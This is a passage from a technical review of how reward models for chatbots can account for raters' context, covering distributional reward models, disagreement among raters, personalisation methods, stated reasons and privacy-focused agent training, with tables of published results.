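where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, called categorical, divides the probability among ten fixed utility levels.

The method can work without a field for profession because divisive answers have a distinctive pattern of wins and losses. Against a rival whose score has a standard deviation of 0.5, an answer with the same spread wins 99.8% of the time if its mean is two points higher and 0.2% of the time if it is two points lower. If the answer's standard deviation is 3, it wins 74% and 26% of the time. An answer that sometimes loses to poor rivals and sometimes beats excellent ones will therefore get a wide spread in training, whatever the reason. The method's main limitation is that the spread doesn't show why the results varied or which raters prefer which answers. A wide spread may mean that clinicians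 and laypeople disagree or that many raters were careless.

The 2023 experiments used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which people had judged some pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The criterion was supposed to be the hidden context, but the requests in the two halves were so different that the reward model could infer it from them. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. This means the hidden context was partly manufactured and the new labels were simulated feedback.

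The researchers measured the effect with $r^2$, the share of the variation in utility that the outputs themselves account for. As expected, it fell when the criteria were mixed. The version with means and standard deviations scored 0.89 on helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on harmlessness data alone and 0.53 on the combination. The researchers then tested whether the extra information could help against jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The reward models scored 187 pairs of responses, each with one safe and one harmful response. "Cautious" in the table means the researchers scored each response by the first percentile of its range, which penalises divisive responses.

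| Reward model | Criteria in training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

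The new models did worse than the standard one until the researchers added the caution. The categorical version then cut the errors from 47 pairs to 25. The result is promising for a small model of the time (Llama-2-7B), but the researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them. Caution is also a poor way to handle differences in need, though it is a reasonable response to danger. In the warfarin case, it would count against the technical answer because people disagree about it, and clinicians would again be served poorly.

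Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested the method on disagreements between real raters. They scored each reward model on how well it separated strongly contested pairs from the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The original distributional method scored 0.55 and 0.57 on two datasets, but predicted individual choices less accurately than Bradley-Terry did. A revised version, which learned from ties and the strength of each preference and allowed for raters judging similar responses alike, scored 0.62 and 0.58 without losing accuracy. Reward models can therefore detect contested pairs in real data, but only weakly. Ties and preference strengths are richer labels that seem to have helped the model find places where the rater's situation might matter, even though they don't describe that situation.

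### How much disagreement comes from underspecified requests?

Missing task context should matter most when a request leaves the asker's needs open. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Raters disagreed about the winner, beyond slight preferences, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by hand, allowing more than one cause for each:

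| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Level of expertise assumed | 10% | 10% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Underspecified requests contributed to about a fifth of disagreements, and the choice between technical and plain language to about a tenth. These shares are rough because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses, without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately with each other on the coding. Some disputes over length may also be about context, since a person in a hurry wants a short answer.

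*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) offers more direct evidence of cause and effect. The researchers took 3,580 requests from five datasets used to test chatbots, and three language models agreed that 1,881 of them needed more context. For example, the answer to "Is coffee good for you?" is different for someone with high blood pressure. The researchers generated follow-up questions and answers to supply the missing details, then collected 2,700 human judgements with and without them. Adding context raised agreement among people by about 3 to 5 percentage points and among AI judges by 3 to 10. In some comparisons, it also changed which of two chatbots ranked higher.

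The two results are similar in size, since a fifth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found is 5% to 8% of all pairs. The measures differ, so the match may be partly luck, but both results suggest that underspecified requests explain a real but fairly small part of disagreement. The experiment's invented details described the asker, while the judges kept their own tastes, so personal context might account for more.

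Experts disagree about as often as ordinary contractors. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and agreed 71.4% of the time, with more agreement on law and science than on art and daily life. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time in 2022. The 2026 paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on its labels, which is reasonable if the model receives only the request and the reports. If some of the disagreement reflects who the experts are or what they wanted the report for, a reward model given that context could predict their individual choices more than 71.4% of the time.

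### Beyond one kind of random error

These findings support Lindner and El-Assady's complaint that standard models treat systematic differences between people as noise. The personal model they want would include a person's knowledge and traits such as conscientiousness, which probably affects how strictly that person judges. A contextual model would include where the interaction happens and the social norms around it. Lindner and El-Assady leave open whether personal and contextual factors can be separated, since a person may be conscientious at work and careless at home.

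Their point that people change over time is also a problem for the hidden-context theory. Siththaranjan and colleagues draw $z$ from a fixed distribution, so the theorem covers a population that disagrees but not one whose opinions shift as people get used to a chatbot. Recording a person's profession once won't capture these shifts either.

The usual account of feedback makes a label depend on one idealised person, an example and some random error: $y_i = f(H, x_i, \epsilon_i)$. A fuller equation would be

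$$y_i = f\big(v(\pi, x_i),\; H_j,\; c_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is still the example and $\pi$ the policy that produced it. The function $v$ represents what the person sees, which may be less than the whole example (such as a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene) or more. $H_j$ is the person judging, and $c_i$ is the context in which they judge. Another person in another context may have written the request, as when an InstructGPT contractor judged an answer to a customer's question, so a complete account needs a second $H$ and a second $c$ for the asker. The equation lists what to record but does not specify the form of $f$, so it makes no predictions by itself.

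People's beliefs about the world also belong in the inventory. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang ran a randomised trial in which 211 participants judged planned routes for a cartoon elf crossing a grid with holes in it. The goal was always to reach a cookie without falling in. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery, and those who thought the edges were dangerous favoured longer routes. The shift appeared whether people compared two routes, corrected a route by dragging it or placed obstacles to make the elf replan, with no significant difference between the three. The instructions were blunt and nearly all the participants came from one university, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

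A training system that assumed everyone knew what the ground was like would have concluded that some people like long walks. Collecting corrections instead of comparisons would not have prevented this mistake, because the corrections depended on the same false belief about the ground. If participants could have added an explanation such as "I'm keeping away from the edge because it's icy," the system could have avoided the mistake.

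## How can a reward model use context once it is recorded?

Even when the training data records that a participant believed the ground was icy, or that a rater is a clinician, a developer still has to connect that fact to the reward model's scores. The developer can train a separate reward model for each group of raters, or a single model that takes a description of the context as an extra input. If the data identifies each rater only by an anonymous number, the developer can try to infer what is distinctive about that person from their past comparisons. Inference is the main alternative to expressive feedback because it needs only ordinary clicks.

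### Separate models and shared ones

A developer can train separate reward models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula once to the laypeople's comparisons and once to the clinicians', then use whichever model matches the person asking. If everyone must get the same answer, the developer also has to combine the models' scores. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) lists several published ways to do this.

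Splitting the data by context to train separate reward models leaves less data for each one. If clinicians made 20% of 10,000 comparisons, their model has 2,000 to learn from. Splitting further by three purposes and two levels of urgency produces 12 models, some with hardly any data. Somebody also has to choose the groups in advance, and each model must learn separately that people dislike factual mistakes. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) reduces this duplication by building each person's adjustment to the reward model from two matrices, one common to everybody and one specific to that person.

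Lee and colleagues use a single model with recorded facts about the person as an input:

$$r(c, x, y) = c^\top \Theta\, \phi(x,y)$$

Here $c$ is a list of numbers describing the person, and $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of features that a language model computes from the request and the answer. The matrix $\Theta$ contains one weight for each pairing of a number in $c$ with a feature in $\phi(x,y)$. In the warfarin example, suppose the only feature is 1 for the technical answer and 0 for the plain one, and $c$ is $(1,0)$ for a layperson and $(0,1)$ for a clinician. Weights of −0.1 for laypeople and 1.0 for clinicians then reproduce both groups' preferences exactly.

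Real matrices are much bigger. With twenty facts about a person and 4,096 features of an answer, the size of the last layer in InstructGPT's reward model, the matrix has 81,920 weights. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that a few underlying patterns explain most of the interaction, such as a taste for simplicity that varies with both age and education. This means $\Theta$ has low rank, and at rank 3 it takes only 12,348 numbers to specify. Using facts about the person as an explicit input also helps when raters and users differ, as when college students supply the feedback for a system that preschool children will use. The method beat alternatives without the low-rank assumption in simulations and on a benchmark whose "users" are mixtures of existing reward models. These tests give little evidence of how well a few recorded facts predict real people's choices.

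A language model can take context as text, so it suits the kind of context people reveal in comments. A comment such as "this is for a leaflet, and the patient is already frightened" does not fit into a fixed list of fields.

### How errors about context become errors in reward

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, worked out how much a system loses by getting the context wrong. Let $\Delta_z$ be the true advantage of answer $y_1$ over $y_2$ in context $z$, and let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability of that context given the request. The average advantage is $\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\Delta_z$. The system has only estimates of both quantities, marked with hats, so it computes $\hat\Delta = \sum_z \hat p(z \mid x)\,\hat\Delta_z$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\hat\Delta_z$ splits the difference in two:

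$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\big[\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big] + \sum_z \hat\Delta_z\big[p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\big]$$

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, so

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \underbrace{\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\big|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big|}_{\text{misjudging answers in a known context}} + \underbrace{\sum_z \big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\big|}_{\text{misjudging the context}}$$

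In the warfarin example, suppose the reward model correctly puts the technical answer's advantage at 1.0 for clinicians and −0.1 for laypeople, but the system guesses that clinicians make up 5% of askers when the true share is 20%. The estimated advantage of the technical answer is then

$$0.05 \times 1.0 - 0.95 \times 0.1 = -0.045$$

The true advantage is 0.12, so the ranking flips even though every judgement within a context was perfect. The error of 0.165 is the largest the bound allows. Any guess at the share below about 9% would flip the ranking. Misjudging the answers can also flip it. If the share is right but the clinicians' preference is estimated at 0.3, the estimated advantage is −0.02.

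The bound can also be too pessimistic. If both groups prefer a correct answer to a wrong one by the same amount, misjudging the share of clinicians does no harm, yet the second sum is still positive. The bound relies on the system being able to estimate how strongly people prefer one answer to another. This can be inferred from comparisons only if people choose with the kind of randomness the Bradley-Terry formula assumes.

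If the context contains no detail, all the error comes from predicting preferences from the request. If the context is as detailed as "the preferred answer is $y_1$", judging is trivial, but inferring the context is as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes, with more detail making answers easier to judge but the context harder to infer. They suggest that developers spend some of their labelling budget on describing contexts.

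### Preferences that reverse with the context

Recording context helps only if reward models respond to it. To test whether they do, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which the preferred answer reverses when the context changes. One request asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer with nutritional facts is preferred if the student is taking a nutrition class, and the answer about restaurant profits is preferred if the essay is for a business competition. Because the preference reverses, a model that doesn't use the context can do no better than chance. One version of the dataset gives the context as a criterion for a good answer, and the other gives it as a scenario. In a check of 100 samples, people agreed with the labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

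| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 0.510 | 0.867 | 0.749 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on this data | 0.511 | 0.985 | 0.962 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 0.516 | 0.925 | 0.811 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.50 | 0.901 | 0.748 |

The models of 2024 could therefore use context, and a small one improved a lot with fine-tuning. They were less reliable when the context contradicted their usual standards. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to rate poor answers higher because they wanted bad examples, which should have reversed most choices. The 8B version of Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with the original preferences 70% of the time on real users' choices from Chatbot Arena, a public chatbot-comparison site, and 87% of the time on a synthetic dataset. The fine-tuned model agreed 52% and 29% of the time, respectively.

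They also tried inferring the context from users' choices. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test set in the role of five invented users, then wrote a profile of each user from some of that user's choices. The fine-tuned model predicted 52.8% of the labels correctly without a profile. Its accuracy rose to 63.7% with profiles inferred from two choices, 69.6% with eight and 76.2% with 32. With the true profiles, it was 80.3%.

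The preference-reversal examples and the user profiles were synthetic. GPT-4 Turbo invented the contexts and the users, and the process favoured examples in which the context clearly determines which response is better. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the practical relevance. Added context helped much less with the real choices from Chatbot Arena. Nobody had recorded why those users asked, so GPT-4 guessed a context, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 saw the user's choice before writing the context, but a context written that way may largely reveal the choice.

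### Inferring context from clicks alone

Variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replaces the written profile with a hidden variable. An encoder network takes several comparisons by one person and returns a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, $z$. The reward model then takes $z$ as an input alongside the request and the answer. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

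$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

$D_h$ is person $h$'s set of comparisons, and $q$ is the encoder's distribution. The left-hand term is large when the model predicts that person's choices well. The right-hand term is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, that grows as $q$ moves away from a fixed bell curve $p(z)$. This penalty discourages the encoder from memorising individuals. Nobody specifies what $z$ means. If some raters keep choosing technical answers, the encoder can learn to give them similar values of $z$, whether or not anyone knows they are clinicians.

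The only extra requirement is several comparisons from the same person. A new user answers a few questions, and the system infers $z$ from the replies. In simulated control tasks, choosing the questions that would reveal the most about $z$ halved the number needed for the same performance. *LoRe* (2025), a simpler related method, learns a shared set of basic reward functions and represents each person by a set of weights on them.

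Past clicks, though, mostly reflect a person's lasting tastes. A clinician who usually wants the mechanism explained will get the same $z$ on a day when they are writing a leaflet, unless they have just made some comparisons with the leaflet in mind.

Poddar and colleagues reported large gains on language data with simulated users, each of whom always chose by one criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. Two teams have since rerun the method on datasets built the same way. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly. "Pooled" means an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with no information about the user.

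| Test | Two types of user: pooled | Two types: hidden variable | Four types: pooled | Four types: hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2 | 49.8 | 74.8 | 53.5 | 61.5 |
| Kim and Kim (2026), Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 62.7 | 57.4 | 57.1 |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), Llama 3.2 1B | 49.9 | 50.2 | 58.5 | 58.6 |

The advantage disappears in both reruns. Kim and Kim, in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traced part of the problem to posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns the same distribution for every user. This reduces the penalty to zero and leaves an ordinary pooled reward model that predicts choices from the request and answer alone. With four types of user, the collapse occurred at every value of $\beta$ they tried. They suggest that a powerful reward model hardly needs $z$, but that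 can't be the whole explanation, since Poddar and colleagues' own version with the 7B Llama 2 reached 76.4% on two types.

Their remedy adds a fictitious user who makes the opposite choice in every pair. Training pushes the encoder to give this user a mirror-image $z$, so the encoder has to encode which answer was chosen. Accuracy with four types rose to 62.2%.

A developer could instead put the past comparisons into the reward model's input as text. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues tested whether such models use the choices or only the surrounding words. They reversed the label on every past choice, so that the history described a user with opposite tastes, and on average 85.95% of previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models were using something in the history, because it raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% in one case, but accuracy on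 new pairs was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before.

Their alternative writes each past choice into a small set of the model's weights, $W$:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$$

Here $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, $v$ is a direction associated with high reward, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the update. With this method, 77.8% of predictions changed when the labels did, and accuracy on two types of user reached about 75%. So clicks contain information about a simulated user that the model can use, if the method forces it to. The models had at most about a billion parameters, and larger ones may make better use of a history given as text.

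### Current models and real people

Recent tests have moved towards stating the context outright. *RewardAnything* (2025) introduced a benchmark that tests whether reward models can adapt to any principle written in plain language. *RLBFF* (2025) introduced another, with 487 pairs of answers in which only one satisfies a stated principle, such as clarity.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can work out the criteria on their own. For each of 2,830 users' questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's known requirements and one that avoided them. Gemini 3 Flash also got the highest score in any subject area, 75.94%. The models had no information about the user for these main scores, so the scores don't measure how well models follow context. The scores were probably above chance partly because the rejected answers were slightly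 less helpful in general, rated 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 against about 4.9 for the chosen ones.

When Ma and colleagues gave the reward models up to ten of a user's past questions, with the accompanying explanations, accuracy fell. Having a separate model first turn this history into a list of likely criteria recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original score. With the true criteria, accuracy was nearly perfect. In terms of Pitis and colleagues' bound, reward models now judge answers well when the context is known, at least on pairs written to differ on exactly those criteria, and most of the remaining error comes from inferring the context.

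Real people's choices are harder to predict. The PRISM dataset contains ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 people in 75 countries, along with their demographics and their own descriptions of how an AI system should behave. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on a subset of PRISM chosen to suit personalisation. An ordinary pooled reward model predicted 63.3% of choices, and variational preference learning predicted 58.3%. The paper's own model, which writes a description of the user and a set of scoring criteria before it judges, predicted 65.3%, or 68.1% when it averaged many attempts and used information from similar users. In *PEBS* (2026), a pooled model predicted 64.0% of choices by PRISM participants whose data was not used to train it.

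These gains are small, but there may not be much room for larger ones. If the 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reflects random inconsistency, even a perfect model of each person could have predicted at most 80% of those choices.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also measured what different kinds of recorded context are worth. They gave OpenAI's o3 model a sample of the PRISM comparisons and added one kind of information at a time:

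| Information about the user | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| Self-description of values | 63.2% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| Importance the user gave to factuality, creativity and so on | 63.6% |
| Persona that the model inferred from past choices | 64.0% |
| User's own statement of how the AI should behave | 64.2% |
| Persona, statement and importance ratings together | 66.2% |

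What people said they wanted helped the model about twice as much as their demographics did, and it helped beyond what the model could infer from their choices. This modestly supports collecting people's statements as well as their choices, though the differences between individual rows are too small to rank them confidently. Every row describes the person, and none provides task context like the clinician's leaflet, so the experiment doesn't show how much such context would add.

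Two years after the original study, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the participants to try chatbots personalised on their own earlier ratings. The study tested trained policies, not reward models, but it is the best evidence on whether personalisation satisfies its users. Each participant compared four chatbots blind. On the first response, they chose the chatbot with a learned representation of their own preferences 31.8% of the time, one trained on everybody's pooled ratings 28.5%, and the generic model 22.0%. After a longer conversation, the individual version scored only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale, so most of the benefit came from training on a varied population.

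The chatbot that received a description of the user in its prompt did worse than the generic model, at 17.7%. Its shorter answers account for much of the difference, so this isn't strong evidence against describing users in words.

Kirk and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four chatbots much as the real ones had. But even when GPT-4o judged the participant's own conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time. Chance is 25%, and people's own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time. Most of the evidence for inferring context from clicks comes from simulated users, so it is weak evidence that a method can tell real individuals apart.

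## Do stated reasons carry the context of a preference?

The simplest way to find out why somebody preferred an answer is to ask them. A clinician who picks the technical answer about warfarin might reply "it explains the platelets", which describes the answer, or "I have to brief the ward team", which describes the clinician's situation. Researchers call both kinds of reply rationales. In most experiments so far, people have mainly described the output.

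### What people leave unmentioned

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), Peng, Sun and colleagues used stated reasons to get more comparisons out of each label. They assumed that people who name the features behind a choice also imply that the other features didn't matter. A training program can then swap the unmentioned features between the two options and keep the same winner. Suppose a person prefers a mushroom with features (0, 1) to one with features (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature, perhaps the amount of poison. The program adds a comparison in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). If two options differ in six features and the person mentions one, swapping every combination of the other five turns one label into 32 comparisons.

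They also asked people which option was better on each feature, and trained the reward model on both kinds of answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{options}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}$$

Both terms are Bradley-Terry penalties, one applied to whole options and the other to single features. Equal weights ($\beta = 0.5$) worked best. The method assumes that an option's reward is a weighted sum of rewards for its features.

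Treating an unmentioned feature as irrelevant is risky, though. Both answers about warfarin are accurate, so nobody choosing between them would mention accuracy, but it would be dangerous for a program to learn from this that accuracy is irrelevant. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, so the swap changes nothing when both options have the same value. Their method can still go wrong when the options differ and the person thinks the difference is too obvious to mention.

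In simulations with perfect labels, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, especially when only one of six features mattered. It also worked with real descriptions from the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues, after GPT-4 had converted them into lists of relevant features. In a study where 36 online participants judged mushrooms, 12 people answered each of three kinds of question. Those who described the important features didn't take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration than those who only compared mushrooms, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only 12 people per group.

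However, Peng and colleagues told the participants which reward functions to judge by, so the participants had no preference or purpose of their own to explain. The study supports the claim that reasons carry more information per label, but it doesn't test whether they carry context. The swapping is also hard to apply to chatbots, because a program can't easily swap the tone of two written answers without changing anything else.

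Reasons can also help a reward model distinguish the cause of a preference from a coincidence. If the technical answers in the training data are usually longer, the clinicians' choices don't show whether they like explanations of mechanism or just length. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) represents each stated reason as a direction in the reward model's internal space, and trains the model to score behaviour mainly by features along that direction. This made reward models up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when accidental correlations changed, and policies performed up to twice as well in new tasks. The method transfers to new tasks because a reason such as "avoids collisions" applies to many of them, but a reason that general reveals little about the particular occasion on which somebody gave it.

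### Ticking reasons from a list

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) replaced written reasons with tags. Annotators compared two paths of a simulated off-road robot with the same start, goal and obstacles, then ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The reward model had two outputs, a reward and a predicted probability for each tag. Training minimised

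$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}}$ averages the following quantity over the comparisons:

$$-\sum_k \big[c_k \log \hat c_k + (1-c_k)\log(1-\hat c_k)\big]$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 if the annotator ticked reason $k$ for the preferred path and 0 otherwise, and $\hat c_k$ is the model's predicted probability of that tick. The last term, the regulariser $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, penalises rewards that are very large or jump from one moment to the next. The tags affect the reward indirectly, because the model computes both the reward and the tag probabilities from the same internal representation, which has to contain whatever predicts the tags.

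The researchers trained reward models with and without each extra term, using 90% of the dataset's 350 comparisons. They then trained policies on the task's own reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three raters compared the resulting paths without knowing which policy had produced them.

| Reward model trained on | Reached the goal safely (weight 0.1 / 0.2) | Preferred by raters (weight 0.1 / 0.2) |
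|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 66.7% / 65.0% | 33.1% / 23.1% |
| Preferences and tags | 73.3% / 68.3% | 65.4% / 66.6% |
| Preferences and regulariser | 75.0% / 81.7% | 68.3% / 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% / 73.3% | 67.2% / 80.0% |

Tags were much better than preferences alone. But the regulariser, which needs nothing extra from the annotators, did about as well as tags at the lower weight and better at the higher one. Adding tags to a regularised model made almost no difference to the raters' judgments. It's plausible that the tags helped mostly by stabilising a model trained on only 315 comparisons, rather than by conveying why people preferred a path. With three raters and four test scenes, the smaller differences in the table mean little. Any study of reasons probably needs a regularised baseline like this one, since a gain over plain preferences could come from the same stabilising effect.

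Other studies add different information to the comparison. In *Tell me why* (2024), people mark the moments that decided their choice, and training penalises the reward model if its score depends most on other moments. *PREDILECT* (2024) learns from preferences with written prompts. Marked moments and Nayak's tags both identify features of the behaviour. A list of tags could include "I was in a hurry", but only if the developer thought of it in advance.

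### Written reasons about privacy

Privacy is a better test for context, because whether it's acceptable to share a fact depends on who is sharing it with whom, and why. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that search a user's files and then send a message on the user's behalf. The team used three open-weight models to generate scenarios and kept those where the models judged that at least one of two draft messages leaked sensitive information. This gave 1,350 pairs of drafts, 1,150 for training and 200 for testing. They then collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people.

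Annotators marked whether each draft leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something relevant to the task. They also chose the better draft and explained why in at least 12 words. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to email a logistics officer a list of households due for food rations. One draft gives names, family sizes and registration numbers, and the other adds medical notes about malnutrition. An annotator preferred the shorter draft because "it only shares operational data". This reason relates what the draft discloses to the purpose of the message, which is a kind of task context, but it includes no information about the annotator.

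Pairs of annotators agreed on 78.1% of preferences, 78.4% of leak labels and 75.8% of omission labels. The agreement on omissions was barely better than chance, since annotators marked only 16.5% of drafts as omitting anything. They hadn't seen the agent's search results, so they mostly judged omissions by comparing the two drafts.

Tamber and colleagues turned the annotations into a reward in two ways:

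- **A judge that reads the annotations.** A language model receives the scenario, the two original drafts, everything the annotators marked and wrote about them, and two new drafts to compare. The researchers don't train this judge, and they tell it to treat the annotations as guidance.
- **A trained reward model.** A language model learns to predict the annotators' preferences and leak labels across the whole training set. When it later compares new drafts, it receives only the scenario and the drafts. Its training leaves out the written reasons and the omission labels, which the researchers considered too sparse.

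Both score a pair of drafts from −2 to +2. For each scenario, the policy writes four drafts, and the reward for draft $i$ is its average margin over the other three:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is positive if draft $i$ is better than draft $j$. A separate penalty for very short drafts stops the policy from protecting privacy by writing almost nothing.

The researchers first tested whether annotations make judges more reliable, measuring agreement with Cohen's $\kappa$ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Among four commercial models judging new drafts, average agreement on leaks rose from 0.47 without annotations to 0.71 with them, and on omissions from 0.25 to 0.44. Judges who read the same notes might agree more even if the notes are wrong, but their agreement with the team's own careful labels on 60 drafts also rose. On leaks, it rose from 0.45 to 0.54 when the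 judge read annotations of the other draft in the pair, and to 0.59 when it read annotations of both. Taking the annotators' majority vote instead gave 0.62.

The researchers then trained three small models. The table shows how often the models' messages neither leaked nor omitted anything, according to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read the annotations for the test scenarios. "String matching" refers to CI-RL, an earlier method that rewards or penalises words and phrases from a list.

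| Model | Before training | String matching | Trained reward model | Judge with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 24.1% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 25.7% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 21.9% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The judge with annotations gave the best result for every model, though GPT-5.5 reached 63.2% without any of this training. The written reasons may not explain the judge's advantage over the trained reward model. That model received neither the reasons nor the omission labels, and it had no annotations for the particular scenario when it scored new drafts. For Nemotron, the two methods produced nearly the same leak rate (28.6% with the judge and 27.8% with the trained model), and the difference came from omissions (51.2% and 62.4%). A reward model that had never learned to penalise omissions could produce that gap even if the written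 reasons had no effect.

Tamber and colleagues didn't test a judge with the same drafts and labels but no written reasons, which would have settled whether the reasons help. In the agreement test, the judges without annotations also lacked the two original drafts, so some of the improvement may have come from the examples. The study does show that some of this material is essential, because training on the scores of a judge with no annotations made the policy worse. It is good evidence for keeping people's judgements together with the scenarios they concern, but weaker evidence for asking people to explain those judgements.

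The evaluation may also favour the judge, since the evaluating models process annotations in much the same way as the judge does. But the improvement isn't just an artefact of that evaluation, because Nemotron's leak rate on PrivacyLens, an outside benchmark, also fell from 49.3% to 38.3% after training with the judge. There are no PrivacyLens results for the trained reward model.

This approach treats the annotators as a single group. The judge receives their disagreements but still gives each pair of drafts one score, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward can obscure legitimate differences in people's privacy norms.

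### Explanations and criteria from large groups

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger collection of reasons, the Community Alignment dataset. It has 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 44% of the annotations include a written explanation. The researchers built it because chatbots' answers vary much less than people's tastes. They surveyed 15,000 people and found that the English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of their preferences along two broad dimensions of values. A typical set of four answers from one model had a 15% chance of including at least one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised that chance to 60%.

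Reasons could partly overcome this limit on comparisons, because people can use a comment to ask for something that none of the answers offers. The dataset would also suit a direct test of context, because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers. Researchers could check whether the reasons given by people who made opposite choices predict each person's next choice. However, the paper's main results concern the variety of answers and don't measure what the explanations add.

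For the CoVal dataset, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of up to 20 value-laden requests and explain their choices. Participants then rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. The cleaned dataset, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), has about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. A shorter version has up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request.

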